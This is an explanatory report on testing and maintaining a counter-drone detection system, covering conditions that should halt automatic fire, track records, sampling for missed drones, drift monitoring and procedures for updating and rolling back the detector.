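| Condition | How the crew or software can tell |
|---|---|
| Visibility or light is worse than in the trials | Visibility and light sensors |
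| The camera is blinded, dirty or out of position | Camera status; a fixed reference object looks wrong or disappears |
| Data on friendly aircraft are missing | Regular test messages; equipment fault log |
| More objects are in the air than in the trials | Number of current tracks |
| The camera repeatedly finds nothing at radar cues | Share of cues confirmed in the last hour |
| Someone has changed the camera, detector or threshold | Version and settings differ from those in the acceptance report |

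The evaluator should test these rules too, for example by covering the lens or disconnecting the data link during a trial. A system that keeps firing automatically fails the test, even if it detects drones well.

### Keeping records in service

Records in some units are still basic. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, reports that some US personnel on recent deployments logged drones in a spreadsheet and had to turn the entries into a new briefing slide each day. One Air Force command sent its detections away for two months of analysis and received a slide presentation that was already out of date. Both accounts come from the head of Base Operations, which is developing the Air Force's replacement for these methods, so she has an interest in making them look bad.

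For each track, a useful record contains the radar reports, camera direction, original images, detector scores, software version and settings, what the operator saw, and what they decided and when. The images should come directly from the sensor. Lenhard and colleagues explain that the sensor's original signal usually cannot be recovered from ordinary thermal video. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell whether the drone was invisible to the sensor or was lost when the camera converted the signal to video.

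A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, recording 25 frames a second at 2 bytes per pixel, produces about 1.4 terabytes of original images a day. Keeping only ten seconds of images for each of 2,000 tracks reduces this to about 330 gigabytes.

### Looking for missed drones

False alarms are easy to find in the records because an operator has checked them. A missed drone looks like any other rejected track, so someone has to examine a sample of the rejected tracks to find the misses.

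On a quiet day at the airbase, the system rejects about 1,980 tracks, and it misses one drone every ten such days on average. An analyst who examined 100 randomly chosen rejected tracks each day would find a missed drone about once every 200 days. If half of the missed drones are among each day's 100 highest-scoring rejected tracks, the analyst would find one about every 20 days by examining those instead. Tracks on which the radar and camera disagree are also worth examining.

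The analyst still needs some random samples, because reviewing only the high-scoring tracks would miss drones that the detector scored near zero. But a small random sample is weak evidence. If 300 randomly chosen rejected tracks contain no drones, up to 1% of all rejected tracks could still be drones, or almost 20 a day.

Neither sample includes drones that never produced a track. To measure how often that happens, the base has to fly its own drones without warning the crew. One such flight a day would provide 59 trials in about two months, across the weather and operator fatigue that occur in that time. Real incursions can't replace these flights, because a base doesn't know how many it missed.

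### Watching for changes

The unit should track the number of alarms, the spread of detector scores, the share of radar cues the camera confirms and image brightness. If a system averages 20 independent false alarms a day, the count should fall between about 11 and 29 on most days. Real counts vary more because birds come in flocks, so the unit should compare new counts with its own records, preferably from the same season.

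A fall in false alarms can be as worrying as a rise, because a dirty lens may stop the detector from marking birds but will also hide drones. A fixed object of known size and temperature, such as a heated plate on a distant mast, can help to identify the cause of a change. If the object looks fainter than it did last month in similar weather, the camera has probably changed. If it looks the same but false alarms have doubled, a change in the birds or the software is the more likely cause.

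### Updating the detector

Sandia's scheme requires new testing and certification after every enhancement. If a supplier releases a new version each month, a six-month false alarm test will not finish before the next version arrives. Delay is also dangerous when opponents introduce new drones. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), the director of the Pentagon's task force said counter-drone work was "advancing so quickly" that the department needed to coordinate its separate efforts.

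A short retest can show whether an update made a large difference. Suppose the old version detected a new jet drone in 2 of 10 flights and the updated version detects it in 10 of 10. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the update almost certainly helps against that drone in those conditions. The ten flights don't show that the new miss rate is below 5%, or that the detector still finds the old drones. The unit would need roughly 300 flights with each version to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 6%.

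A unit can do much of the comparison between the old and new versions in a few hours by running both on the same recorded flights and looking at those where the results differ. If the new version finds 12 drones that the old one missed and misses 3 that the old one found, it is probably better overall. Someone should still review the 3 misses, because if they all involve the same type of drone at night, the update may have created a serious weakness that the total hides.

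Recordings can't show where the new version would have pointed the camera, because the old version helped to steer it when they were made. The next step is to run the new version on live images for at least three days without letting it raise alarms, while the old version keeps operating the system. This gives an early measure of false alarms, though only for the weather and birds during the trial. A few flights can then test the complete system, including the cueing.

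If the need is urgent, the base could use the new version to alert operators after these checks but keep automatic fire switched off until the version has completed the full number of trials. The crew would quickly get better detection of the new drone, and an operator could still stop a wrong shot.

The unit should keep the previous version ready, with its alarm threshold, calibration and camera settings. The old detector with the new threshold could perform worse than either complete version, because the same score may mean something different in each. Before the update, the unit should decide what will trigger a return to the old version, such as two missed test flights in a week, and who can order it. Going back also loses the update's improved detection of the new drone, so the crew needs another way to watch for it, such as a second sensor or an extra operator.
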